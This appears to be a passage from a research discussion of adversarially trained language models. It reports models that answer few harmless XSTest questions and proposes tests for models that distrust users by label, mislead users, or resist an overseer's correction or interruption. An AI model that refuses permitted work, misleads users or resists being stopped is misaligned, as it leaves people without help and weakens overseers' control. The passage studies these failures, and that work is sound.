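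A model can also learn to refuse nearly everything without training against simulated users. Latent adversarial training attacks a model by disturbing its internal activity, not by sending it written requests. Liu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained this way answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. Paulus and colleagues found that a version based on a slightly older Llama answered 62.0%. Both figures are well below those for the original models.

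Even if a model is really suspicious, it might distrust the wording of a request rather than the person making it. A researcher could test this by varying who appears to make the same request, for instance a stranger, a nurse or the model's own supervisor. A model that had learned to distrust people labelled as users should answer more often when the request comes from someone labelled differently. Refusal rates would also not detect a model that answered its users but misled them.

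The defender can stay safe by withholding an answer from a user, but when an overseer tells it to stop or undo something, the safe response is usually to comply. Each Self-RedTeam game consists of one request and one answer, so the defender never receives a correction. Having learned to resist pressure from users, it might resist a correction that arrives as a user's message, or it might treat the correction as an ordinary instruction. Researchers could test this by interrupting self-play models and models trained without an attacker halfway through the same harmless task, then comparing how often each one stops.
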